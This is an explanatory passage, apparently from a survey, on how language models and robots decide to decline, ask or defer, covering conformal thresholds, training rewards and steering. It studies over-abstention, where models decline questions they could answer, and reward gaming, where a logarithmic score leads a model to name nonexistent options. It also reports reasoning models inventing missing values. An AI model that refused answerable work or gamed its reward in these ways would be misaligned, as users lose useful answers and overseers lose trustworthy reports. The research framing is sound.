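An operator limited by staff time rather than by an error target can set the threshold without any answers marked right or wrong. To send 10% of problems to a person, Zellinger and Thomson set the cut-off at the reasoning length that 90% of the model's replies stay under. This fixes the share of problems the model answers but doesn't control its error rate. When DeepSeek-R1 deferred 20% of problems, its accuracy on the rest rose from 94% to 97%, but two of those three points came from deferring the first 7.5%.

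### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods choose a threshold from marked answers in a way that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied them to a language model that can decline. The operator picks a limit α, such as 10%, and marks n answers. She then takes the lowest threshold at which

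(wrong answers given + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

In the table, n is 20. One wrong answer gives 2/21, or 9.5%, which is within the limit, but two would exceed it, at 14.3%. The system therefore still gives its 11 most confident answers.

The extra 1 stands for the next question, whose answer nobody has marked yet. If the operator could mark it too, she would have 21 marked answers and could choose the lowest threshold at which the system gives at most two wrong ones, since 10% of 21 is 2.1. If the questions come in random order, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 21, so the chance that it is one of those wrong answers is at most 2/21. Because she can't mark it, she has to assume that the system will answer it and get it wrong. This assumption can raise the threshold but never lower it, and a higher threshold never increases the number of wrong answers. The chance of a wrong answer to the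 new question is therefore still at most 10%.

The argument works for any confidence score. A poor score reduces coverage but not safety. However, the guarantee has two limits.

The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. A system that answers only 20% of questions could be wrong on half of those answers and still meet a 10% limit. The guarantee also holds only on average over repetitions of the procedure, each with a new set of marked questions. The operator has only one set, and it may be an unlucky one. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested versions that hold for 95% of such sets. One general-purpose version, with a 5% limit and 900 marked answers, still declined every question.

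In the main experiments, Gemini Pro answered each question, wrote ten more answers with some randomness, and estimated how many of the ten agreed with the original. That estimate was the confidence score. The Temporal Sequences questions ask when a person could have visited a place, given where others saw them during the day. The table compares the conformal threshold with one that only had to meet the 5% limit on the marked answers. The figures are percentages of all test questions, averaged over ten draws.

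| Marked answers | Plain threshold: wrong | Plain threshold: declined | Conformal threshold: wrong | Conformal threshold: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 | 19.9 | 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 23.3 | 5.4 | 35.6 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 33.7 | 3.5 | 37.6 |
| 3,200 | 3.6 | 32.1 | 3.5 | 33.1 |

With ten marked answers, the formula gives at least 1/11, or 9.1%, so no threshold can meet a 5% limit and the system declines every question. Meeting that limit takes at least 19 marked answers. With 100 or more, the two thresholds behave much alike, and the quality of the score matters more than how the threshold is chosen. With 3,200 marked answers and the same 5% limit, the system declined 61% of questions when it used a score based on the probability of the answer's text, nearly twice as many as when it used a score based on agreement. On TriviaQA, whose answers are short, the two scores did about equally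 well.

### Who marks the answers

A guarantee about wrong answers depends on what the operator counts as wrong. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had Gemini Pro judge whether each answer to the Temporal Sequences questions matched the reference, and a manual check found 4 mistakes in 100 judgements. They calculated that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points higher than the measured one, a gap as large as the 5% limit.

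*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much faulty labels can weaken a conformal guarantee, using models that turn questions into database queries. A model's query is usually labelled correct if it returns the same result as a reference query on one database. But two queries with different meanings can return the same table by coincidence. In a small database, for instance, the customers who joined last year may also be the only ones who live in Leeds. The researchers used these labels to calibrate a conformal threshold meant to limit wrong answers to 10% of questions. Two experts then judged the answers without seeing the labels, and found that 20.0% of one model's questions and 17.2% of another's ended in a wrong answer.

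A stricter test that compares results on several databases was also unreliable. The experts judged only 37% and 36% of the answers it rejected to be wrong, as well as 18% and 15% of those it accepted. People who know the policies should therefore mark an insurance assistant's answers, or at least a sample large enough to check the automatic marker.

### Limiting the error among the answers given

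Most operators care about selective error, the error rate among accepted answers, because their customers see only those answers. Later conformal methods try to limit it directly. Some earlier ones deleted doubtful claims from an answer, but *COIN* (2025) points out that this can also remove many accurate claims and leave a vague reply. COIN instead accepts or withholds the whole answer. According to *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026), COIN limits selective error with an upper confidence bound, and a later method, LEC, limits it less conservatively.

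LEC requires that

wrong answers given + 1 ≤ α × answers given

The stronger guarantee needs more marked answers. For a limit of 10%, it requires at least ten answers without a mistake, or 20 with one. In the table of 20 answers, the first mistake is at place 5 and the second at place 12, so no threshold qualifies and the system declines every question.

Selective error under LEC's rule can exceed the limit even when the questions are independent draws from one source, as Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) showed with a constructed case in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*. The conformal argument relied on the fact that a higher threshold never lets more wrong answers through, but a higher threshold can raise selective error.

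Their remedy starts from a threshold shown to be safe, by some margin, on a separate set of graded answers. The system may then lower the threshold past no more than a fixed number of further scores. On three sets of questions, this often let the system answer more than the original threshold did, though it gained little when the margin was small. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, address the opposite worry, that a safe system will hardly ever answer, by also guaranteeing a minimum chance of answering.

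A model that errs more often than the limit allows must decline some questions, whatever the threshold. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that any method that keeps errors within the limit must decline at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the questions, where μ is the model's error rate when it answers everything and α is the limit. With μ = 30% and α = 10%, the minimum is 22%, which is enough only if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. The invented assistant in the table has to decline 45% because some of its right answers score lower than its wrong ones.

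### KnowNo, a robot that asks

A robot can use the same mathematics to decide when to ask for help. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built such a system, called KnowNo. Suppose a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model proposes four actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.

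To set the threshold, the researchers mark the correct option in many example scenes and record the probability the model gave it. Suppose there are 19 scenes and the target is to include the correct option 85% of the time. The method multiplies 19 + 1 by 0.85 to get 17, so the threshold must admit the correct option in at least 17 of the 19 scenes, which makes it the third-lowest of the 19 probabilities. If that is 12%, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 12%. It acts if only one option is left, and if both bowls are left, it asks which one the user means.

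This basic guarantee also holds only on average across sets of example scenes. Ren and colleagues wanted a guarantee that would hold for 99% of such sets, so they used 400 scenes and a stricter threshold. By their formula, meeting a target of 85% then requires calibrating for about 89%. Marking the scenes took between one and a half and four hours.

In an office kitchen, with a target success rate of 85%, the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials but asked for help in 67%. When it never asked, it chose a correct plan in 62%. A simpler method, which added options from most to least likely until their probabilities reached a set total, had the same success rate but needed help in 81% of trials. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options labelled D and E regardless of content, the planner still met the target but asked for help 86% of the time. When a robot arm sorted toy food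 over several steps, it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials.

The guarantee covers only the plan. In the kitchen, the robot completed just 76% of the tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee also assumes that the person always picks the correct option and that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly. For example, if the description leaves out the metal bowl, nothing in it would prompt the robot to ask for help.

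### When a good threshold goes bad

The conformal argument requires exchangeability, which means that the new question is as likely as any marked one to come at any place in the order. This condition fails when users start asking different kinds of questions.

Suppose that, at a given threshold, an assistant gets 5% of its answers about burglary wrong and 25% of its answers about floods wrong. If floods account for 10% of the answers it gives, the selective error is 7%. After a storm, floods may account for 70%, which raises the error to 19% even though neither the model nor the threshold has changed. Marking the answers to a sample of recent questions would reveal the increase. Separate thresholds for floods and burglary would prevent much of it, but setting them requires enough marked answers on each topic.

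Xie and colleagues doubt that questions in real use are often exchangeable with those used to set a threshold, so they tested their methods on problems from sources other than those used for calibration. Good results on such a test are reassuring experimental evidence, but no longer a guarantee.

A threshold also goes out of date when the provider updates the model. Reasoning length, for example, can differ widely between models. On the mathematics problems that Zellinger and Thomson used, Qwen3 wrote an average of 10,800 tokens and o3 wrote 2,200, so a cut-off that sends a person the tenth of Qwen3's answers with the longest reasoning would probably send almost none of o3's. Scores can also change meaning while staying on the same scale, since the accuracy training that Zhang and colleagues tried often made a model's own signals worse at ranking answers. After an update, the operator therefore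 has to reset the threshold using newly marked answers. A sudden change in coverage can warn the operator without any marking, but the error can also change while coverage stays the same.

### Unequal effects on groups

Even if the average error among answers meets the target, declining may help some people much more than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested classifiers on five datasets of photographs, X-rays or texts, each with a misleading clue. In the X-ray dataset, the task was to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube. It then tends to miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may be undiagnosed.

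Average accuracy rose on all five sets as the models declined more often. For the group with the lowest accuracy, the results varied:

- On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise hair colour, accuracy in that group fell, because the model was often most confident where it was wrong.
- On the X-rays, photographs of birds and online comments, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
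- On pairs of sentences, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model declined half of all cases, but accuracy in the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

The researchers also compared each model with a hypothetical one that had the same numbers of right and wrong answers, spread randomly across the groups. The real models served the worst group less well than the hypothetical ones did. Training that aimed for similar accuracy in every group largely solved the problem, and declining then helped all groups. But this method requires knowing who belongs to which group during training.

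These were classifiers from 2020, but chat models can show a similar pattern across languages. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested Qwen and Jais, a model built for Arabic and English. The table gives their selective error in percent.

| Model and language | All questions | Most confident 60% | Most confident 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
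| Qwen, English | 43.9 | 30.8 | 9.8 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 57.0 | 49.3 | 35.4 |
| Jais, English | 63.1 | 59.0 | 44.8 |
| Jais, Arabic | 69.2 | 65.8 | 54.3 |

The English and Arabic questions came from different tests, so part of the gap may be due to harder questions. An operator who wants an error rate of at most 10% could let Qwen answer a fifth of the English questions, but the most confident fifth of its Arabic answers has more than three times that error rate. A single threshold for both languages could give Arabic speakers more wrong answers, while separate thresholds would leave them with very few answers.

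### Declining or asking

If the user has left something out, the assistant can ask for it. The cost rule extends to this choice. Let q be the chance that the answer will be right once the user has replied, and c the cost of the question to the user. Asking and then answering earns on average

q(1 + k) − k − c

In the flooded cellar example with k = 3, suppose the assistant is 60% sure that the policy covers the damage, and would be 95% sure if it knew which policy the customer holds and where the water came from. Answering now scores −0.6 on average, and declining scores 0. Asking for those two details scores 0.7, after subtracting 0.1 for the customer's trouble. It still scores 0.3 if half the customers never reply.

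With k = 99, the same reply would bring the assistant only to 95%, which is below its threshold, so it would have to decline after wasting the customer's time. Asking makes sense only if the reply could raise the assistant's confidence above the threshold. It doesn't help when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, as with a stranger's birthday.

A single confidence score can be low for either reason, so it can't be used to distinguish these cases. KnowNo's list of remaining options is more informative. Ren and colleagues tested vague descriptions of objects ("receptacle"), numbers ("a few blocks") and positions ("next to the green bowl"), and in each case the robot can use the list to identify what to ask about. Users can also answer a choice between two named bowls more easily than a request to be clearer.

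Xie and colleagues count the phrases of doubt in a reasoning model's working, and this count can also indicate when the model should ask. A conformal method sets a limit on the count so that at most, say, 5% of ordinary, solvable problems will exceed it. When the count exceeds the limit, the operator can have the model decline or ask. Unlike conformal abstention, which protects against wrong answers, this method protects against needless interruptions.

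When a model is left with several possible answers, the user cannot always help it choose. If a robot hesitates because it does not know whether a bowl is safe in a microwave, the user may not know either. A customer who asks whether her insurance policy covers floods can tell the model where the water came from, but asking her about the coverage would only repeat her question.

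## Training and steering models to decline

A threshold withholds some of a model's answers without changing the model. Developers can also make the model itself decline by instructing it, training it further, or altering its hidden states as it runs.

### Asking the model to decline

The simplest method is to instruct the model. The operator adds a sentence such as "If you are not sure, say that you don't know" to the prompt, or includes "I don't know" in a list of answer options. This works even when the operator rents the model and can see only its text output.

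In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) tested such instructions on Abstain-QA, their set of 2,900 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover simple facts, exam subjects and Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India. Each has five options, one of which is "I Don't Know/None of the Above". In half the questions, the researchers replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, making the "don't know" option correct.

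Six models answered each question under several prompts. The simplest prompt showed the options without comment, and another warned that wrong answers have bad consequences. The researchers also tested each prompt with an added request to reason step by step. The table gives some results, in percent, for the exam questions.

| Model | No warning: answerable, right | No warning: unanswerable, declined | Warning: answerable, right | Warning: unanswerable, declined |
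|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.0 | 26.0 | 75.0 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, step by step | 80.8 | 39.4 | 79.2 | 59.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.0 | 2.4 | 58.2 | 9.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step by step | 63.6 | 15.6 | 42.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.6 | 18.6 | 26.6 | 71.4 |

When given only the option to decline, GPT-3.5 Turbo declined just 2.4% of the unanswerable questions. With both the warning and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo declined 59% of them, and the warning lowered its score on the answerable questions by less than two points. With the same warning, Mistral 7B declined 64% of all the exam questions, which implies that it declined 57% of the answerable ones, compared with about 8% for GPT-4 Turbo when it reasoned step by step.

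The results depended as much on the subject of the questions as on the model. On simple facts, GPT-4 Turbo with the warning declined 98% of the unanswerable questions and got 87% of the answerable ones right. On Carnatic music, the warning and the reasoning raised the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 33% to 85%, but lowered the share of answerable questions it got right from 48% to 33%.

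Part of that fall may come from models honestly reporting that they don't know, since the scoring counts "I don't know" on an answerable question as a loss even if the model would have guessed wrong. The fifth option is also ambiguous, because a model that knows the subject can choose it to mean that none of the other four is right. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Operators still have to test an instruction on their own model, since "if you are not sure" does not specify whether to decline below 60% or 95% confidence.

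### Training on examples of "I don't know"

In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue a model's training on questions paired with the replies they want. To teach a model to decline, they first need to find out which questions it cannot answer. *R-Tuning* (2023) has the model answer questions with known answers. For each question the model gets wrong, a program replaces the correct answer in the training set with "I do not know the answer" or similar words, leaving the other answers unchanged. The developers then fine-tune the model on the edited set.

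Replacing the answers the model lacked is the simpler of two versions in the paper. The main version keeps the right answer in every example and adds a statement of whether the model is sure, so the model still trains on the answers it lacked. The experiments used models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. On questions that have no answer, the models trained on replaced answers declined at a very high rate, while ordinarily fine-tuned models seldom did.

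The relabelling also leads to over-abstention. If a model answers a question correctly four times in ten but happens to fail when tested, the developers train it to say simply "I don't know", even though an answer that is right 40% of the time would be useful in a trivia app. A model that fails most questions about minor footballers may learn to decline questions about any footballer. The labels also go out of date, because they describe what the model could answer before the retraining.

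Zhang and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before the training, the model could answer at least 57% of the TriviaQA questions correctly. Afterward, it answered 49% of the questions, with right answers to 43% of all questions and wrong answers to 6%. These figures imply that at least 8% of all questions went from a right answer to "I don't know", even if the model could previously have answered the whole 6% correctly.

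Researchers disagree about whether training a model to decline carries over to new subjects. *R-Tuning* presents declining as a general skill that carries over. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that found the skill transfers poorly between subjects, and that fine-tuning can even weaken a model's existing tendency to decline.

The disagreement may come partly from the test questions. Anyone can tell from the wording of "How long will it be before artificial intelligence takes over the world?" that nobody knows the answer. A model can learn to recognise such wording in questions on any subject. A question about a small insurer's terms is worded just like one about a large insurer's, so the model has to detect a gap in its own knowledge to decline only the one it can't answer.

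Luo and colleagues also showed that changing a few examples can change this behaviour. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a given behaviour, to select 2.5% of a fine-tuning set. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects on four small models. Replacing the answers in these examples with "I don't know" made the models decline more of the unanswerable questions, and replacing them with confident answers made the models decline fewer. Both replacements had a larger effect than the same changes to random examples. An ordinary fine-tuning set may therefore make a model guess more because it contains a few confident answers to questions that did not warrant them, even if nobody considered abstention when building it.

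Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of replies instead of single replies. For each question, developers supply a better and a worse reply, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. To teach the model to decline honestly, they can rank "I don't know" above a wrong answer on questions it fails, and a right answer above "I don't know" on questions it can answer. The second kind of pair directly discourages over-abstention.

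*Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2024) used such pairs to test a different skill, declining harmless topics on command. A model meant to decline questions about rivers should also decline questions about the Nile but still answer those about oceans. Prompting and steering made models decline the named topic more often than fine-tuning did, but their success dropped by 21% to 26% for narrower topics, such as particular rivers, compared with 7% for supervised fine-tuning. The test doesn't measure whether a model can detect its own ignorance, but it suggests that examples can teach a broader rule than an instruction does.

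### When a reward makes guessing pay

Reinforcement learning doesn't require example replies. The model writes several answers to each question, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. Whether the model learns to decline therefore depends on how the program rewards declining.

If a model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including declining, then an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p. Guessing therefore beats declining whenever p is above 0, even when p is very low, as with a guess at a stranger's birthday. *TruthRL* (2025) compares a right/wrong reward of this kind with a three-way reward, which gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Under the three-way reward, a guess has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so it beats declining only if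 p is above 50%. If the reward for declining is a instead of 0, this threshold becomes (1 + a)/2, which is 75% for a = 0.5 and 25% for a = −0.5.

The training method in *TruthRL*, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the others the model wrote for the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows the calculation for two invented groups of eight answers.

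| Answers in the group | Reward | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of declining | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 declines, 6 wrong | right/wrong | none given | 0 | 0 |
| 2 declines, 6 wrong | three-way | none given | +1.7 | −0.6 |
| 4 right, 2 declines, 2 wrong | right/wrong | +1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 4 right, 2 declines, 2 wrong | three-way | +0.9 | −0.3 | −1.5 |

With the right/wrong reward, the model learns nothing about declining from a hard question, and learns from an easier one that declining is as bad as an error, so its tendency to decline can only fall. In the experiments, this tendency quickly dropped to nearly zero with the right/wrong reward, while the three-way reward preserved it. The three-way reward also discouraged unnecessary declines. In groups that contained both a decline and at least one right answer, the share of declines fell during training.

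Training does not always produce the behaviour that the arithmetic shows is best under each reward. Zhang and colleagues trained models by this method with declining worth +0.5, 0 and −0.5 points, which should have lowered the confidence threshold for answering from 75% to 25%. On TriviaQA, the share of questions that Qwen3-8B answered only rose from 77% to 78% to 79%. The share changed by less than five percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. In the ninth, Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, it fell when it should have risen, from 46% when declining earned half a point to 38% when declining lost half a point.

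### Rewarding honest confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) leaves the choice of threshold until after training. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

reward = correct − (correct − q)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted part is the Brier score. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% earns −0.01.

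Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) trains a model to state a confidence q with its answer. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and that maximum is p². The reward therefore favors both accurate confidence and better answers. A model trained this way does not decline on its own, so the operator adds a threshold on the stated confidence.

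Other scoring rules also reward honest confidence, but some of them reward deliberately wrong answers too. A logarithmic rule replaces the Brier penalty with ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. If the model has a 50% chance of being right and reports it honestly, it scores an average of 0.5 for correctness minus 0.69 from the logarithmic term, or −0.19. It would score 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The deliberately wrong answer scores higher whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65%.

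This happened in a toy task where the model had to predict one of several options. With the logarithmic rule, it nearly always named an option that did not exist and gave it zero confidence, so its accuracy and calibration error were both 0.00. With the Brier rule, its accuracy was 34.4% and its calibration error was 0.02.

### Training models to fail gracefully

Rewarding a model for declining carries the opposite risk, that it stops trying. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the cause and proposes a remedy. The paper assigns a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and c, a number between 0 and 1, for a safe fallback, such as saying "I don't know", restoring a database to its earlier state or handing the task to another model. An attempt has a higher expected reward than the fallback when its chance of success is above c.

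In the simplest test, a small network could either find its way through a maze or take an easy path to a safe square. With c = 0.4, two standard training methods, GRPO and RLOO, soon trained the network to go to the safe square every time. RLOO had the same result with any c of 0.3 or more, but with c = 0.1, use of the safe square fell towards zero.

The cause lies in how these methods learn. They compare the results of several attempts at the same task. Once a model falls back almost every time, nearly all the results in a group are alike, and training has almost nothing to compare. Arora and colleagues proved that the learning signal shrinks in proportion to the probability left for the other outcomes. Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

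(1 − c) × ln(chance of success) + c × ln(1 − chance of error)

Suppose a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, errs on 1% and falls back on 98%, with c = 0.4. If its success rate rises to 2% and its fallback rate drops to 97%, its average reward rises by only 0.006. The logarithmic objective rises by 0.6 × ln 2, or about 0.42, so a rare success has a large effect on training. At least one attempt in the group still has to succeed, because this method also has nothing to compare when every attempt falls back.

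The new objective is also less strict than the reward it replaces. If an attempt at a problem succeeds with a fixed probability p below c, the best policy under the original reward never attempts it, while the best policy under the logarithmic objective attempts it a share (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time. With c = 0.8 and p = 10%, the model would attempt the problem 22% of the time and err 20% of the time overall.

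The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Each model learned five levels of caution at once, from c = 0 to c = 0.8, with the level indicated by a sentence after the problem. The sentence for the most cautious level begins "Be quite careful and avoid guessing". On AIME, a mathematics competition, the larger model answered 79.1% of problems incorrectly at the least cautious level and 8.9% at the most cautious, while its share of correct answers fell by 3.1 percentage points.

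These error rates are shares of all problems, including those the model declined. At the boldest level the model solved at most 20.9% of the problems, so at the most cautious it solved at most 17.8%. Its errors at the most cautious level, 8.9% of all problems, therefore make up at least a third of the answers it still gave. That is far better than four in five, but anyone relying on an answer still has to check it.

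GracefulRL had more successes at each error rate than RLCR with a threshold. It also worked in Minesweeper, where the model chooses one square at a time, so a single confidence score for a finished answer is of little use. A model that avoided the mines but ran out of turns earned the fallback reward.

| Training | Puzzles solved (%) | Games lost to a mine (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 67.4 | 17.0 |
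| GracefulRL, c = 0.25 | 66.0 | 13.4 |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.5 | 77.4 | 6.0 |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.75 | 73.6 | 5.6 |
| RLOO, c = 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At c = 0.5, the fallback reward even raised the success rate. Arora and colleagues suspect that careful play leads to safer positions, from which winning is easier. The model trained only for success made most of its errors late in the game, when winning had become unlikely and a safe move earned no reward.

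The caution the mathematics model learned also carried over to questions on history and medicine, at least when the prompt asked for it. The model was tested without further training on AbstentionBench, a broad test of whether models decline unanswerable questions. Its F1 score for abstaining rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size. The researchers call this a hint of generalisation, and they did not test large models or long tasks such as programming.

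### Longer reasoning and missing information

The worry that training makes models less willing to decline predates these methods. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Larger models with more training to follow instructions avoided fewer questions and often gave a wrong answer where an earlier model had given none.

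Since then the problem has shifted towards reasoning models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The prompt told the models that information might be missing and to decline if it was. The instruction-tuned versions did better at declining unanswerable questions than at answering the others, while the reasoning versions did worse at declining. The comparison shows that models trained to follow instructions can still decline, though it does not overturn the *Nature* result, which concerned questions that have answers.

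The same researchers gave 24 of the questions to people recruited online and analysed 83 people's replies. People recognised most unanswerable questions and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The reasoning models tended to write more when information was missing. They usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their working but carried on, sometimes by making up a likely value for the missing number and calculating with it.

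The researchers therefore designed a reward, called SURE, that penalises working done after the model has noticed the gap:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here "correct" is 1 if the model rightly answers or declines, n is the number of sentences in the working, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If a model first mentions the gap in sentence 10 and declines after 40 sentences, it earns 0.625. If it declines after 12, it earns 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, but in a check for this, k mostly stayed the same or decreased.

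The paper compares SURE with two simpler rewards on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. SURE raised the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined by an average of 17.5 points according to the results section, though the abstract gives a gain of 14.7%. All three rewards raised this share, so the increase did not depend on the penalty on extra sentences. But their effects on accuracy differed: on answerable questions, it fell by 3 points with SURE, 2 with a reward for correctness alone, and 9 with a plain penalty on length. SURE also shortened the models' reasoning by 44%.

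The training and test questions came from the same two collections, so the study provides little evidence about transfer to other questions. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, a far larger share than most assistants would receive. A developer who copies this mix should check that the model does not start treating ordinary questions as if they lacked necessary information.

### Keeping the decision outside the model

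A model trained to decline may also have learned to answer better, and the two effects are easy to confuse. Zhang and colleagues separate them with an exact formula. If the system answers a share c of the questions, its selective error is

original error rate / c − answering gain − (1 − c)/c × share of withheld answers that were wrong

The answering gain is the number of mistakes that training corrected, minus the number it introduced, as a share of the questions answered. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a system withholds 30 of its answers, 24 of which are wrong. With no answering gain, 16 of the remaining 70 answers are wrong, a selective error of about 23%. A gain of 5 points lowers it to about 18%, even if the system gets no better at choosing which answers to withhold.

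The researchers applied the formula to models trained with TruthRL's three-way reward and to models without that training that declined when semantic entropy, a measure of how far repeated answers differ in meaning, passed a threshold. Both methods declined the same number of questions. On average, 84.3% of the questions the trained models declined were ones the original model got wrong, compared with 84.6% for semantic entropy. The trained models made fewer errors only because they answered better, with an average gain of 5.1 points.

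This suggests a simpler method, in which the model is trained only for accuracy and a separate confidence score then determines which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues call it TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". The table gives selective error in percent, averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions. In each row, all three systems answer the same share of questions.

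| Training method for declining | Its own selective error | Untrained model with a probe | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL, declining earns 0 | 26.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| UCPO, which adjusts its rewards during training | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 |

A probe on the hidden states of the untrained model already beat R-Tuning and UCPO. The results against TruthRL were closer. Across the three values for declining, TAPS had lower error than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its error was 1.5 points lower on average. It was 5 points lower on the reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, but slightly higher on the other two models.

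With TAPS, an operator can set one threshold for a trivia app and another for advice on medicines without retraining. Arora and colleagues also obtained several levels of caution from one model, but no experiment compares the two approaches directly. For short factual questions, the separate score looks like the better first choice if the operator can read the hidden states or pay for repeated answers. Training has a clearer purpose when a model acts in many steps, because the model may need to stop before there is any answer to score.

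### What happens inside the model

Researchers have begun to find the parts of a network that make it decline. *On the biology of a large language model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes one mechanism. According to the summary in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026), the model has a default circuit for not answering. When the model recognises a name, features that mark the name as known suppress this circuit, and the model answers. Lindsey and colleagues could make the model decline or hallucinate by intervening on these parts.

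Models hallucinate when the suppression happens by mistake. A name may be familiar enough to switch off the default even though the model has not learned the fact in question. This would explain why, in a HalluHard experiment, models declined questions about invented artworks more readily than questions about real but obscure ones. It also suggests why "I don't know" is hard to teach by example, since a model can recognise a painter's name without knowing when she was born.

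Itai and colleagues looked for a simpler internal sign of declining that covers ambiguity as well as missing knowledge. They wrote pairs of questions that differ in a single detail. "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is ambiguous, because more than one film has that title, while "When did the 2006 film Casino Royale come out?" is clear. For missing knowledge, they replaced the name of a real novel with an invented one. They recorded the hidden states of Qwen3-4B for 64 such pairs and subtracted the average for the clear questions from the average for the ambiguous ones. The difference is a direction in the space of hidden states. They computed a second direction for missing knowledge in the same way.

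Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden state at one layer while the model runs, without changing the model's weights. Without steering, Qwen3-4B confidently answered 1940 when asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. With the ambiguity direction added, its reasoning mentioned that there had been several pieces of legislation, and its answer was a request for the user to specify which bill.

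Adding a direction made the model decline more of both the ambiguous questions and the questions about invented things. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, and random directions had no effect. Directions computed from unmatched sets of questions had less effect, probably because they also captured other differences between the sets.

The ambiguity and missing-knowledge directions overlap only a little, with a cosine similarity of 0.16 (1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated).

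Steering also made the model decline more of the questions it should have answered. Adding a direction therefore seems to act partly like a change in threshold, affecting how readily the model declines without making it much better at telling which questions to decline. The researchers measured whether the model declined but did not score the answers it still gave. They tested two small models on questions built the same way as those used to find the directions, so nobody yet knows whether the method would help with a customer's question about a flooded cellar.

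## Deciding which cases go to a person

Suppose a claims handler has time for one more of the assistant's questions. The best choice depends on how well the handler would answer each question as well as how unsure the assistant is, so it may not be the question on which the assistant is least sure.

| | Chance that the assistant is right | Chance that the handler is right | Gain from handing over |
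|---|---|---|---|
| Case one | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| Case two | 80% | 95% | +15 points |

Suppose an assistant has a 60% chance of being right on case one and an 80% chance on case two, while a human handler's chances are 50% and 95%. If the assistant defers whenever its confidence is below 70%, the handler gets case one. The expected number of right answers is then 0.50 + 0.80 = 1.30, which is fewer than the 1.40 the assistant would get alone. Giving each case to whoever is more likely to be right sends the handler case two instead, for an expected 0.60 + 0.95 = 1.55. Case one might depend on an obscure clause that handlers also misread, and case two on a note in the customer's file.

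Sending a question to a person when the assistant's confidence falls below a threshold works well if the person is about equally good at every question, because the person can then improve most on the answers the assistant is least sure of. But people often struggle with the same questions as models, as Shi and colleagues' crowd workers did.

### The objective and the rule

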